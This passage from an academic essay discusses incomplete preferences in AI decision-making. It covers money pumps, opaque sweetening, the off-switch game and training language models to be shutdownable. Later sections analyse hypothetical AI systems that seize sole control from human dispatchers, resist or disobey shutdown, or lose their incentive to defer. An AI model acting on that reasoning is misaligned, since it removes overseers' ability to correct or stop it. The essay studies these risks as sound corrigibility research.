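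A short menu can still improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they put out forest fires one square at a time. An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares that scored within about $\varepsilon$ of the best. The agent in effect made the decision at $\varepsilon = 0$, and the player had every option at $\varepsilon = 1$. Players did best with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, about 30% better than people playing without help and about 2% better than the agent alone.

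Like $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ controls how much the person decides, and the experiment shows that a designer can tune such a number by measuring results. But the researchers could measure results only because the game has a single score, the number of healthy squares left when the fire is out. No experiment can find the best $\delta$ for choosing between soldiers and civilians this way, because people would first have to agree on which choices were right.

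Narrowing the options can also reduce people's sense of autonomy. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, asked 274 people to oversee simulated delivery drones through ten emergencies. Everyone saw six possible actions but, depending on their group, could select one, two, four or all six. People with only one selectable action made more accurate decisions because that action was always correct. But they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten emergencies. Two selectable actions were enough to avoid this. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately, though that doesn't show which caused which.

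These experiments support keeping a menu short and removing near-duplicates. None of them offered people a Pareto front of conflicting values, so they can't show whether people who choose from one make ethical trade-offs they would still endorse after more thought.

### Who chooses and who answers for the result

The person choosing from the menu is often not the one who bears the consequences. In the medical example, the patient has the best claim to choose between two more years of life and less suffering, but a public health service might be paying. In the energy grid, each user sets thresholds for their own comfort and for equity, and a user who sets the equity threshold at zero lets the agent ignore their neighbours. It would be reasonable to let people set the thresholds that affect only themselves and have the whole community agree on the others.

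The Amazon dams affect millions of people, but only a few planners see the menu of plans. Carla Gomes, a researcher on the dam study, told the environmental news site Mongabay that the model is an initial filter and no substitute for field work with traditional communities. But communities that join after the filtering can choose only among the remaining plans, and the algorithm may already have discarded the one they would have preferred.

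Some people reject the whole menu. In the same article, Philip Fearnside of Brazil's National Institute of Amazonian Research opposed any Amazon hydropower plant above 10 megawatts and favoured wind and solar power. Gordon Holtgrieve, an ecologist who wasn't involved in the study, thought planners should look for ways to reduce electricity demand. A menu of dam portfolios that all meet a fixed energy target contains neither option. The people affected therefore need a say in the objectives and targets before any algorithm runs, as well as in the final choice.

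Responsibility should follow the same division. An operator can fairly be held responsible for choosing among the options shown, but not for the software's removal of an option. If a program discards a drug before checking for allergies, and the doctor picks the best of what remains, the fault lies with whoever designed the filter. An overseer who is offered only one action has hardly made a choice. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began manipulating the data to regain influence over the result, which made it harder to tell who had decided what.

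To keep this clear, an organisation could record which options the algorithm removed and why, what the operator saw, and who set the thresholds. The record matters most when no person made the final choice. If an agent reuses an old answer, the user who defined the context in which that answer applies may not have foreseen the new case. If a random draw sends the rescuers to the civilians, the soldiers' families can question only the people who set the cutoff and decided to let the agent choose at random.

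## Whether incomplete preferences lead to bad sequences of choices

An agent that picks one of two incomparable options can't have picked the worse one, but a series of such choices can still leave it worse off than it needed to be. Suppose a rescue system has sent its only helicopter to collect ten soldiers and their vehicle. Someone proposes diverting it to ten civilians, and since the system ranks neither group above the other, it may agree. Someone then proposes turning back for the soldiers, and the system may agree again, though there is no longer enough fuel to lift the vehicle. It saves the soldiers but loses the vehicle, when it could have saved both by refusing the first proposal.

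Call the soldiers with their vehicle $A^+$, the soldiers alone $A$ and the civilians $B$. The system prefers $A^+$ to $A$ and ranks neither against $B$, so it can swap $A^+$ for $B$ and then $B$ for $A$. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump because in the usual examples the agent loses money.

### The argument step by step

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses pumps of this kind to argue that rational preferences are complete, meaning that a rational agent either ranks two options or regards them as tied. In simplified form, he relies on these premises:

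- Foresight: the agent knows in advance which offers it will get. Losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options that have gone.
- Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the fault lies in the agent's preferences or beliefs.
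- Independence of future choices: whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
- Invulnerability: if some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation.

Unexploitability implies that going from $A^+$ to $B$ to $A$ is irrational. Separability implies that turning back for the soldiers is not the mistake, because $A^+$ is no longer available by then and $A$ is no worse than $B$. If the preferences are rational, the mistake must be the first diversion. Whether that diversion is a mistake can't depend on later choices, so it is a mistake even if the helicopter goes on to save the civilians.

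This doesn't yet count against incomplete preferences. The system can satisfy every premise by keeping $A^+$, and its preferences don't require it to accept either proposal. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing". It is also a poor way to exploit the system, which might stop at $B$.

Cyclic preferences are easier to exploit. Suppose an agent holds $A$ and prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. An exploiter offers to swap $A$ for a slightly worse version of $A$, then for $B$, then for $C$, and stops as soon as the agent accepts. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers $C$ to $A$. Foreseeing this, it would accept the second because it prefers $B$ to $C$. Foreseeing that, it accepts the first because it prefers even the worse version of $A$ to $B$. Its preferences require each of these choices. This argument, due to Gustafsson, doesn't assume completeness, so it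 applies to an agent that acts on every pairwise probability above some threshold, since that rule can produce cyclic preferences.

### A pump for cautious agents

Gustafsson exploits the caution of an agent with incomplete preferences to force a loss on it. Suppose the helicopter is going to collect the soldiers and two vehicles. More vehicles are better, but no number of vehicles makes the soldiers comparable with the civilians. The system will get up to four offers, and the offers stop once it accepts one.

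| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | soldiers, one vehicle | offer 2 | accept |
| 2 | soldiers, no vehicle | offer 3 | either |
| 3 | civilians, one vehicle | offer 4 | accept |
| 4 | civilians, no vehicle | soldiers, two vehicles | either |

The reasoning starts at the bottom of the table and works up. At offer 4 the options are incomparable, so the system might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the civilians and no vehicle, which is worse than accepting, and could not lead to anything better than accepting. So it would accept offer 3. At offer 2 its choice would then be between the soldiers without a vehicle and the civilians with one, and it might again choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks losing a vehicle and cannot lead to anything the system prefers to accepting. So it accepts offer 1 and gives up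 a vehicle that it could have kept by refusing all four offers.

The argument depends heavily on separability. Gustafsson argues for caution without assuming anything about what the agent expects to do later, so he applies the argument even to an agent that is certain it would refuse offer 4. That is hard to accept, since an agent that is certain to keep both vehicles has nothing to be cautious about.

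### Refusing what is worse than a rejected option

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a simple defence, which is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. A system that gave up $A^+$ for $B$ would then have to refuse $A$.

This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent turns down $X$ to reach a choice between $Y$ and $Z$. Because it plans ahead, it does this only if at least one of them is not worse than $X$. Suppose the rule then excludes $Y$ because $Y$ is worse than $X$. The agent cannot prefer $Y$ to $Z$, because then $Z$ would also be worse than $X$ and the agent would not have turned down $X$.

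The rule also prevents the four-offer pump. After refusing offer 1, the system can't accept offer 2, and after refusing offer 3, it can't accept offer 4. Refusing offer 1 can now lead only to the civilians with one vehicle or the soldiers with two. Neither is worse than what offer 1 provides, and one is better, so the same cautious reasoning leads the system to refuse it.

Thornley was responding to a common claim in AI safety that "coherence theorems" prove an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. None of the theorems cited for this claim proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy completeness and three other conditions, but it implies nothing about losses. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.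 Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who violate these conditions will follow dominated strategies, but they need premises such as separability, which a designer can reject.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general proof. Petersen's agent compares whole plans. At each step it lists the plans it finds acceptable and rejects any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Such an agent never follows a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed, even when chance affects the outcomes. Looking ahead does not guarantee this unless the agent also rejects plans in this way. The guarantee can fail if options appear that the agent did not foresee, but Petersen points out that unforeseen options can also cause problems for an agent with complete preferences.

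### The cost of letting history count

Under these rules, two agents with the same preferences and the same options may have to act differently. Suppose two helicopters can each save either ten soldiers without a vehicle or ten civilians. The first never had a chance to save a vehicle, so it may save either group, but the second passed up that chance, so it must save the civilians.

Gustafsson objects that the lost vehicle is a sunk cost. The helicopter can no longer save it, so it is hard to see why the vehicle should affect the decision. The objection is especially awkward for Eckersley's approach in this case, because one reason to leave the two groups unranked was that a vehicle shouldn't determine which group lives, yet the choice between them now depends on a vehicle that nobody can save.

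A defender can reply that the system made its decision when it diverted the helicopter, and the rule only makes it follow through. That is convincing if the system knew about both proposals, because the only sensible reason to divert was to save the civilians. It is less convincing if the second proposal was a surprise, because losing the vehicle would then be bad luck rather than bad planning, and there would be less reason to let the loss count.

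The rule also works only if the system reliably remembers its past choices. If one copy of the system diverts the helicopter and another copy that has no record of this turns it back, the pump works on the two copies together. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley suggests that systems which learn from scattered comparisons may need to keep records and to "regret" past actions that look worse after further learning. He does not work out how this would affect their next choice.

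### Whether the agent's preferences become complete in practice

An agent could also avoid the pump by refusing any change it doesn't prefer. In an earlier post, John Wentworth described an agent like this, which won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, and saw nothing necessarily wrong with it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell retract this view and argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

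An agent that refuses too many changes can end up with a worse outcome. Suppose one change to a rescue plan would save three more civilians and two fewer soldiers, and a later change would save three more soldiers and two fewer civilians. If a soldier's life could be worth anything from half to twice a civilian's, neither change is clearly an improvement, so the agent refuses both. Making both changes would have saved one more person from each group.

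An agent that compares whole plans would accept both changes if it knew they were coming. But commenters on Petersen's post argue that such an agent has in effect completed its preferences, because once it has picked a plan, it behaves exactly as if it had always ranked that plan's outcome highest. They compare the agent to a committee with one member for each utility function, whose members could all gain by agreeing in advance on how to trade one objective against another.

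Petersen replies that picking an option is different from preferring it. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay. An onlooker can then predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have gone to the water, and may do so if it faces the same choice tomorrow. Both sides are partly right about the helicopter, because the system acts as if civilians came first during the mission but can put soldiers first in the next one.

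That freedom could still shrink over time, as the list of rejected options grows. Petersen proves that it doesn't shrink at all if no new options appear. For when new options do appear, one of the proofs sorts options into classes, so that any two options in the same class are comparable and any two from different classes are not. The agent is then always free to choose between the best options of different classes.

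This result is of limited use because such classes often don't exist. Rescuing nobody is worse than saving ten soldiers and worse than saving ten civilians, so it would have to be in the same class as both, but those two options are incomparable with each other. Another of Petersen's results avoids this problem. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it can still choose freely among options that are incomparable with one another, as long as it has encountered no option that it prefers to any of them. Eckersley most wants the agent to have this freedom among undominated options.

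### Drawing a ranking more than once

An agent with an uncertain ordering can end up in the same position by chance. Suppose it gives a probability of 75% to the ranking with soldiers first and 25% to the ranking with civilians first, and draws one of them at random for each decision. Two independent draws conflict with probability

$$2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%.$$

In half of these conflicts, the helicopter would lose its vehicle. This happens when the first draw puts civilians first and the second puts soldiers first, so that the system diverts and then turns back. The probability of this is 18.75%. Both rankings place $A^+$ above $A$, so the outcome is worse under every ranking the system considers possible. Over ten draws, the chance of at least one conflict is about 94%.

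The system could instead draw a ranking once and keep it. Its choices would then be consistent, but there is a 25% chance that the less probable ranking would decide all of them. Over 100 rescues, separate draws would put civilians first about 25 times, while a single draw would do so every time or never. The average is the same, but with a single draw the violations would systematically favour the same objectives. Eckersley sees avoiding this as the main advantage of sampling.

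A reasonable compromise is to draw a ranking once per mission. The helicopter then won't turn back halfway, and no ranking is likely to govern every mission. The designer has to decide where a mission ends, which is difficult if several rescues share fuel. Alternatively, the system could draw afresh for each choice but refuse anything that every ranking places below an option it has already turned down. That would stop it from going back for the soldiers without their vehicle, but its choices would again depend on history.

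Eckersley's other rule is to act on the most probable ranking if its lead is large enough. This avoids random reversals, but the less probable ranking would then never affect what the system does.

### A dollar in the left box

Incomplete preferences can cause trouble even in a single choice when its outcome is uncertain. Thornley's example of two incomparable prizes is a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to either one doesn't settle the choice between them. Suppose a coin toss determines which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box.

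| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | egg and $1 | album |
| Tails | album and $1 | egg |

The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced this puzzle, known as opaque sweetening. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes an attitude of "tortured ambivalence" towards such prizes. The left box offers the same chances of better prizes. For any utility function $u$, its advantage in expected utility is

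$$\tfrac12\bigl[u(\text{egg}+\$1)-u(\text{egg})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[u(\text{album}+\$1)-u(\text{album})\bigr],$$

which is positive if an extra dollar is always an improvement. An agent that represents its partial order by a set of utility functions must therefore prefer the left box. The three stochastic orderings that Rahmani and colleagues compared for the robot bee also favour it.

But whichever way the coin landed, the left box's contents are not better than the right box's. Someone who knew the result would have no preference, so it seems odd to insist on one before knowing it. Doody builds on this puzzle in *Hard Choices Made Harder* to show that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

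In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend choosing the left box. They point out that people can't always adopt the attitudes they would have with full information. Suppose one bet pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails. Anyone who knew how the coin landed would prefer one of the bets, but someone who doesn't know should be indifferent between them.

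They also offer a positive argument, which works by moving prizes around. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg | album | nothing |
| 2 | nothing | album | egg |
| 3 | album | nothing | egg |
| 4 | album | egg | nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one before only in that a prize and "nothing" have swapped places. A prize is clearly better than nothing, so the two are comparable, and only the chance of getting the prize should matter. Someone should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next and, by transitivity, between the first and the last. The first and last differ only in that the egg and the album have swapped places between states 1 and 2. So it shouldn't matter which box holds the egg and which holds the album, and the extra dollar makes the left box better.

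Anyone who resists this conclusion must reject transitivity, deny that people comparing two gambles can ignore states in which both give the same result, or care which state yields the prize even when a gamble offers only a prize or nothing. All three seem harder to accept than choosing the left box.

### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

Choosing the left box doesn't settle a related dispute about negative dominance, the principle that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one prize of the first to at least one prize of the second. Preferring the left box satisfies this principle because the egg with a dollar is better than the egg alone, even though the two prizes occur in different states.

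Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes a collector, Mira, for whom this principle causes trouble. She would not prefer trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, to keeping her present collection. A coin toss between these two trades would, on average, give her one more of each. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise each additional matchstick, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk.

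Lederman shows that standard assumptions require her to prefer the coin toss to her present collection. Write each change as (matchsticks, marbles):

1. Start with a gamble that gives $(4,0)$, $(-4,0)$, $(0,4)$ or $(0,-4)$ with equal probability. It combines a fair bet on matchsticks with a fair bet on marbles, so Mira should be indifferent between playing and not playing.
2. Improve two of the results by adding four marbles to $(-4,0)$ and four matchsticks to $(0,-4)$. They become $(-4,4)$ and $(4,-4)$, and Mira should now prefer to play.
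3. Two of the four results, $(-4,4)$ and $(0,4)$, differ only in matchsticks, so Mira should be willing to replace each with their average, $(-2,4)$. Likewise, she should accept $(4,-2)$ in place of $(4,0)$ and $(4,-4)$.

The result is a coin toss between the two trades. Mira should prefer it to her present collection, although she prefers neither trade to that collection. Lederman finds this bizarre. If Mira could choose either trade or keep what she has, her preferences would not settle the choice, but if a coin toss determined which trade she made, she should clearly accept. He develops a theory that keeps negative dominance and gives up the independence condition for mixed gambles. But he also doubts this theory, and considers whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete.

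Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance. In their example, a job offers a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package beats its average on both pay and holiday. Someone could reasonably prefer the fixed package to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

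The example is persuasive because someone who is neutral about risk can sensibly judge pay and holidays by their averages. It is less obvious that rescues should be judged this way. In the earlier example, a coin toss between saving ten soldiers and saving ten civilians ranked above saving four people from each group for certain. That ranking also violates negative dominance, because neither result of the toss ranks above the certain plan. Anyone who wants survivors from both groups has a good reason to object to the ranking.

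### Presenting menus and taking actions

Money pumps and repeated draws are problems for a system that acts. A system that only presents menus makes no swaps itself, but the people using it can still make a bad sequence of choices. One officer might divert the helicopter during the day and another might turn it back at night, without either choosing a bad option from their menu. The system could help by showing the second officer that someone has already turned down a better version of the plan. It shouldn't remove the plan from the menu, because the officer may have learned something new, and because removing it would impose the rule about rejected options without anyone's agreement.

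Disputes about gambles affect both kinds of system, since a program that compares uncertain options may remove some before anyone sees them. Removing the right-hand box does little harm, because someone who doesn't know the result of the coin toss has little reason to give up the dollar. Removing options in violation of negative dominance is riskier. Suppose one rescue plan will save either ten soldiers or ten civilians, with equal probability, depending on the weather, while another will certainly save four of each. A filter that relied on expected utilities could remove the second plan, and the commander would never learn that this compromise existed.

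The designer can prevent this by letting the program remove an option only if at least one possible result of the alternative is better than at least one possible result of that option. The menu will be longer, but the commander can then decide whether the average number of survivors is what matters. A system that has to send the helicopter itself can't leave that undecided.

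## Whether uncertain objectives make powerful systems safer

A powerful autonomous system with little supervision could cause much more harm than the loss of a vehicle. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* ends with two conjectures about such systems.

Eckersley's totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with mathematically certain, open-ended and monotonically increasing objectives, for which more of what they aim for always counts as better, will in all or almost all cases adopt sub-goals of disabling or disempowering other agents. The pluralistic non-convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with mathematically uncertain objectives will not adopt such sub-goals unless the other agents are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

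The second conjecture doesn't follow from the first. Even if every agent whose objective is certain sought power over others, agents with uncertain objectives might do the same.

### Instrumental convergence

Both conjectures build on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Money, fuel and staying switched on help with almost any goal. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Eckersley emphasises that some people, companies or governments will probably work against almost any very specific objective, so it may be rational for an agent with that objective to take away their power to do so.

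Eckersley limits the first conjecture to open-ended objectives because he thinks bounded ones are easier to fix. Nick Bostrom had argued that even an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips might never stop checking its count. Eckersley replies that a designer could probably prevent this by rounding the agent's estimated chance of success or by applying a small penalty to each extra action. The conjecture covers "almost all" open-ended objectives, which leaves room for ones intricately tuned to preserve every other agent, though he doubts that anyone can define one.

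Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that instrumental convergence supports conclusions like these only with further premises. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. So the conclusion depends on which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each.

A claim about "almost all" objectives also depends on how objectives are counted. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs perfectly in training. They show that in some new situations most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained systems carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a model that has learnt not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

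Eckersley sees the same pattern in politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty. People who doubt that they know what is best are more likely to tolerate others who want something different. The analogy is suggestive, but a ruler can be unsure what to do with power and still want more of it, since money and soldiers are useful for almost any goal.

### When every ranking favours control

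The second conjecture has the same problem. Suppose a rescue system shares its helicopters with a human dispatcher, who uses some of them for other work. Sharing saves four soldiers and four civilians, while sole control would save six of each. The system is uncertain whether a soldier's life is worth twice a civilian's or half as much, so it uses the two functions from earlier, $u_1 = 2s + c$ and $u_2 = s + 2c$. Sharing scores 12 on both functions and sole control scores 18, so the partial order ranks sole control higher.

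An uncertain ordering gives the same result whatever its probabilities. Eckersley's margin rule wouldn't make the system ask anyone either, because sole control is best with probability 1.

The conjecture's exception might cover this case, since the dispatcher takes helicopters away from both soldiers and civilians. But if competing for useful resources counts as a threat to a wide range of objectives, the exception covers a great many people, and the conjecture gives no reason to think they are safe. If it doesn't count, the dispatcher is a counterexample to the conjecture.

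The conjecture has more support when the other agent's decisions serve one objective at the expense of the other. Suppose the dispatcher's decisions save two more soldiers and two fewer civilians than the system would save alone. Removing the dispatcher would lower $u_1$ by 2 and raise $u_2$ by 2. A system certain of $u_2$ would prefer to remove the dispatcher, while one uncertain between the two functions would have no preference.

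A designer could also add a third function that measures how much control people keep. Sole control by the system would score lower on this function, making the two options incomparable. But a system that chooses freely between incomparable options might still take control. The protection would come from the value placed on human control, which a designer could also include in a scalar objective as a large penalty for reducing it.

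### How the uncertainty can average out

If the system puts probabilities on utility functions that share a scale and maximises the average, even the protection for people who take sides disappears. With probability $q$ on $u_1$, the average is

$$q(2s+c) + (1-q)(s+2c) = (1+q)s + (2-q)c.$$

This is expected choiceworthiness again, which is a scalar objective. At $q = 0.25$ it assigns 1.25 to a soldier and 1.75 to a civilian, so removing the dispatcher who favours soldiers is worth $-2.5 + 3.5 = 1$. The system now acts exactly like one with a certain objective, even though it started with an uncertain one.

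*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent can replace a distribution over reward functions with its average only if it cannot learn anything more about the reward. When a person's decisions carry information about what the agent should be doing, the uncertainty affects its behaviour.

### The off-switch game

In their game, a robot's objective is to maximise a person's utility, but it has incomplete information about what the person wants. It can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off, which has a utility of 0.

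Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the person. If the robot has 60% credence that the plan is good, acting immediately has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. A person who always chooses correctly would allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. In the last column, the person chooses correctly only 90% of the time.

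| Robot's credence that the plan is good | Act immediately | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the robot's credence $p$ is at least 50% and the person is right with probability $r$, waiting is worth $10(r-p)$ more than acting. The robot therefore gains by waiting only if the person is more likely to be right than the robot's best guess.

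Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the plan might be good or bad. They also analyze the case where the person makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. They suggest that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

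Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence about what people want will propose worse plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more plans to choose from.

The game supports a narrower claim than Eckersley's second conjecture. The robot keeps its off switch because it expects the person's decision to carry information about its objective. If lightning switched it off just as often, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. The argument therefore gives the robot no reason to respect people from whose decisions it would learn nothing about that objective.

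### When deference fades or fails

The robot's reason to wait also weakens as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes this as an obstacle to using moral uncertainty to make an AI accept correction. People might argue that the AI should let them shut it down because they know something about its ideal target that it doesn't. But the AI would usually do even better by learning the target from them first, and once it had learnt all it could, it would no longer have that reason to let them shut it down. In the table, the robot moves down the rows until waiting for an imperfect person does more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's incentive may also disappear if it has other sources of information about its objective.

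If the robot has correctly learnt what people want, losing the incentive to defer to them may do little harm, since it would overrule them only when they were mistaken. The danger is that it becomes confident in a wrong view of what they want.

An AI could also be unsure about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. People could correct it about the colour but not about making paperclips, because every objective it considers possible favours them.

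*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the robot's model can remove its reason to obey. In one game, a safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the person knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and always takes it. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers their average result by 2.5. Since no game can gain them more than 2, their average result is negative whatever orders they give.

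Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty robot calculates a higher expected value for continuing. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. The average result is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

This problem can occur even if deference doesn't fade, because the faulty robot may still be completely unsure which case applies while being wrong about something it doesn't doubt. Carey therefore recommends designs whose safety depends on one small, verified module rather than on the whole reward function and every prior probability being right. Simple versions of this idea also have problems, since a faulty robot may have no reason to keep such a module working.

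### Why uncertainty may be necessary

Benavoli and colleagues rework the game so that the robot learns a person's utility from a set of their choices. The robot then suggests an alternative to the status quo, and can implement it, do nothing or defer to the person. In the basic version, the person has one utility function but may make random mistakes.

| | Robot certain of the person's utility | Robot uncertain |
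|---|---|---|
| Person always chooses correctly | deferring is as good as the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| Person makes mistakes | deferring is never optimal | it depends on the amounts of uncertainty and error |

So when the person is imperfect, the robot must represent its uncertainty to remain under supervision, but this may not be enough. As the last row of the earlier table shows, a robot that is certain which option is better can only lose by giving an error-prone person the chance to pick the other one. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learnt from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

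A robot that is certain of its objective will not defer to a person if asking carries a penalty, even if that person never makes mistakes. A person who wants to keep control should therefore not penalise the robot for asking.

Incomplete preferences matter here because when a person is forced to choose between incomparable options, their choices look like mistakes, and a robot that is certain of its objective would not defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person can report incomparability and otherwise chooses correctly, no alternative dominates deferring. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility function, because the robot may find deferring and acting incomparable and then need another rule to make it defer.

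These results assume that the robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility, that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that it has a correct model of how the person makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can fail if the robot and the person hold different beliefs about the facts. Uncertainty is "necessary" only within this framework, since Carey's hard-coded robot obeys a shutdown instruction without any doubt about its objective.

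### Giving shutdown strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues' own solution to the shutdown problem also relies on priority. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown the person has ordered and never causes one the person hasn't ordered. They assume that preferences about the task are independent of preferences about shutting down, so the robot's utility is the sum of two parts, one for shutting down or staying on and one for the task. They prove that the robot can meet both requirements only if the shutdown part depends on the person's instruction.

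A designer could give the robot a bonus for obeying. Suppose obeying is worth 50 and each task is worth up to 10. The bonus outweighs any one task, but six tasks together could be worth 60, and the robot would then do better to disobey. Enough tasks could outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the robot couldn't tell good work from bad.

They therefore use a lexicographic ranking, with obedience first and the task second. It is complete and its top priority is certain, so it is almost the opposite of Eckersley's proposal. The robot can still be uncertain about how well its plans serve the person's other goals, and can defer to the person on those.

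Strict priorities are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot whose first priority was never to kill anyone might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk. They think giving shutdown strict priority is easier, since the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But a robot that could slightly raise its chance of obeying by checking its off switch again would have to put that check ahead of all its work. Benavoli and colleagues also assume the person never makes a mistake about whether to order a shutdown, and they leave open how to build such a priority into a real system.

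### Incomplete preferences about shutdown

Elliott Thornley uses incomplete preferences to address shutdown directly. Thornley had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers staying on will try to prevent its shutdown, while one that prefers being off will try to cause it. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent prefers good work to bad work over 50 steps, but has no preference between running for 50 steps and running for 100.

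Carey examines an older proposal that makes an agent value shutting down exactly as much as continuing, and finds that a trivial benefit on one side can determine what the agent does. Such a tie would be less reliable than incomparability, which can survive a small improvement to one option, as in the example of the commander's vehicle.

But Thornley's agent isn't morally uncertain and may be completely sure of its goal. Its designers leave different lengths unranked, whether or not one is really better, as a failsafe in case the goal turns out to be wrong. Eckersley leaves outcomes unranked because people are unsure of their value, and would often want the system to ask those people, whereas Thornley's agent chooses a length at random.

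Training encourages this by having the agent repeat the same task and reducing its reward each time it chooses a length it has already chosen. The agent earns the most by varying the length and doing as well as it can at each one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on language models and on agents that collect coins in gridworlds. It scored the gridworld agents against the best possible result for the length they chose. In unfamiliar gridworlds, agents trained this way scored 11% or 17% higher than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm.

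In October 2026 the team updated the language-model results after finding that the order of the options had partly caused the earlier ones. They retrained four open models and gave them a type of choice that was not in the training data. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, in which case its work scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, in which case its work scores 9. It can change the chances to 25% and 75%, but its work would then score only 1 or 7. The change raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score at either shutdown time, so an agent of the kind Thornley wants would decline.

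The table shows how often models accepted such offers. In the low-gain test, accepting raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, new method | Low-gain test, conventional training | Low-gain test, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
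| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

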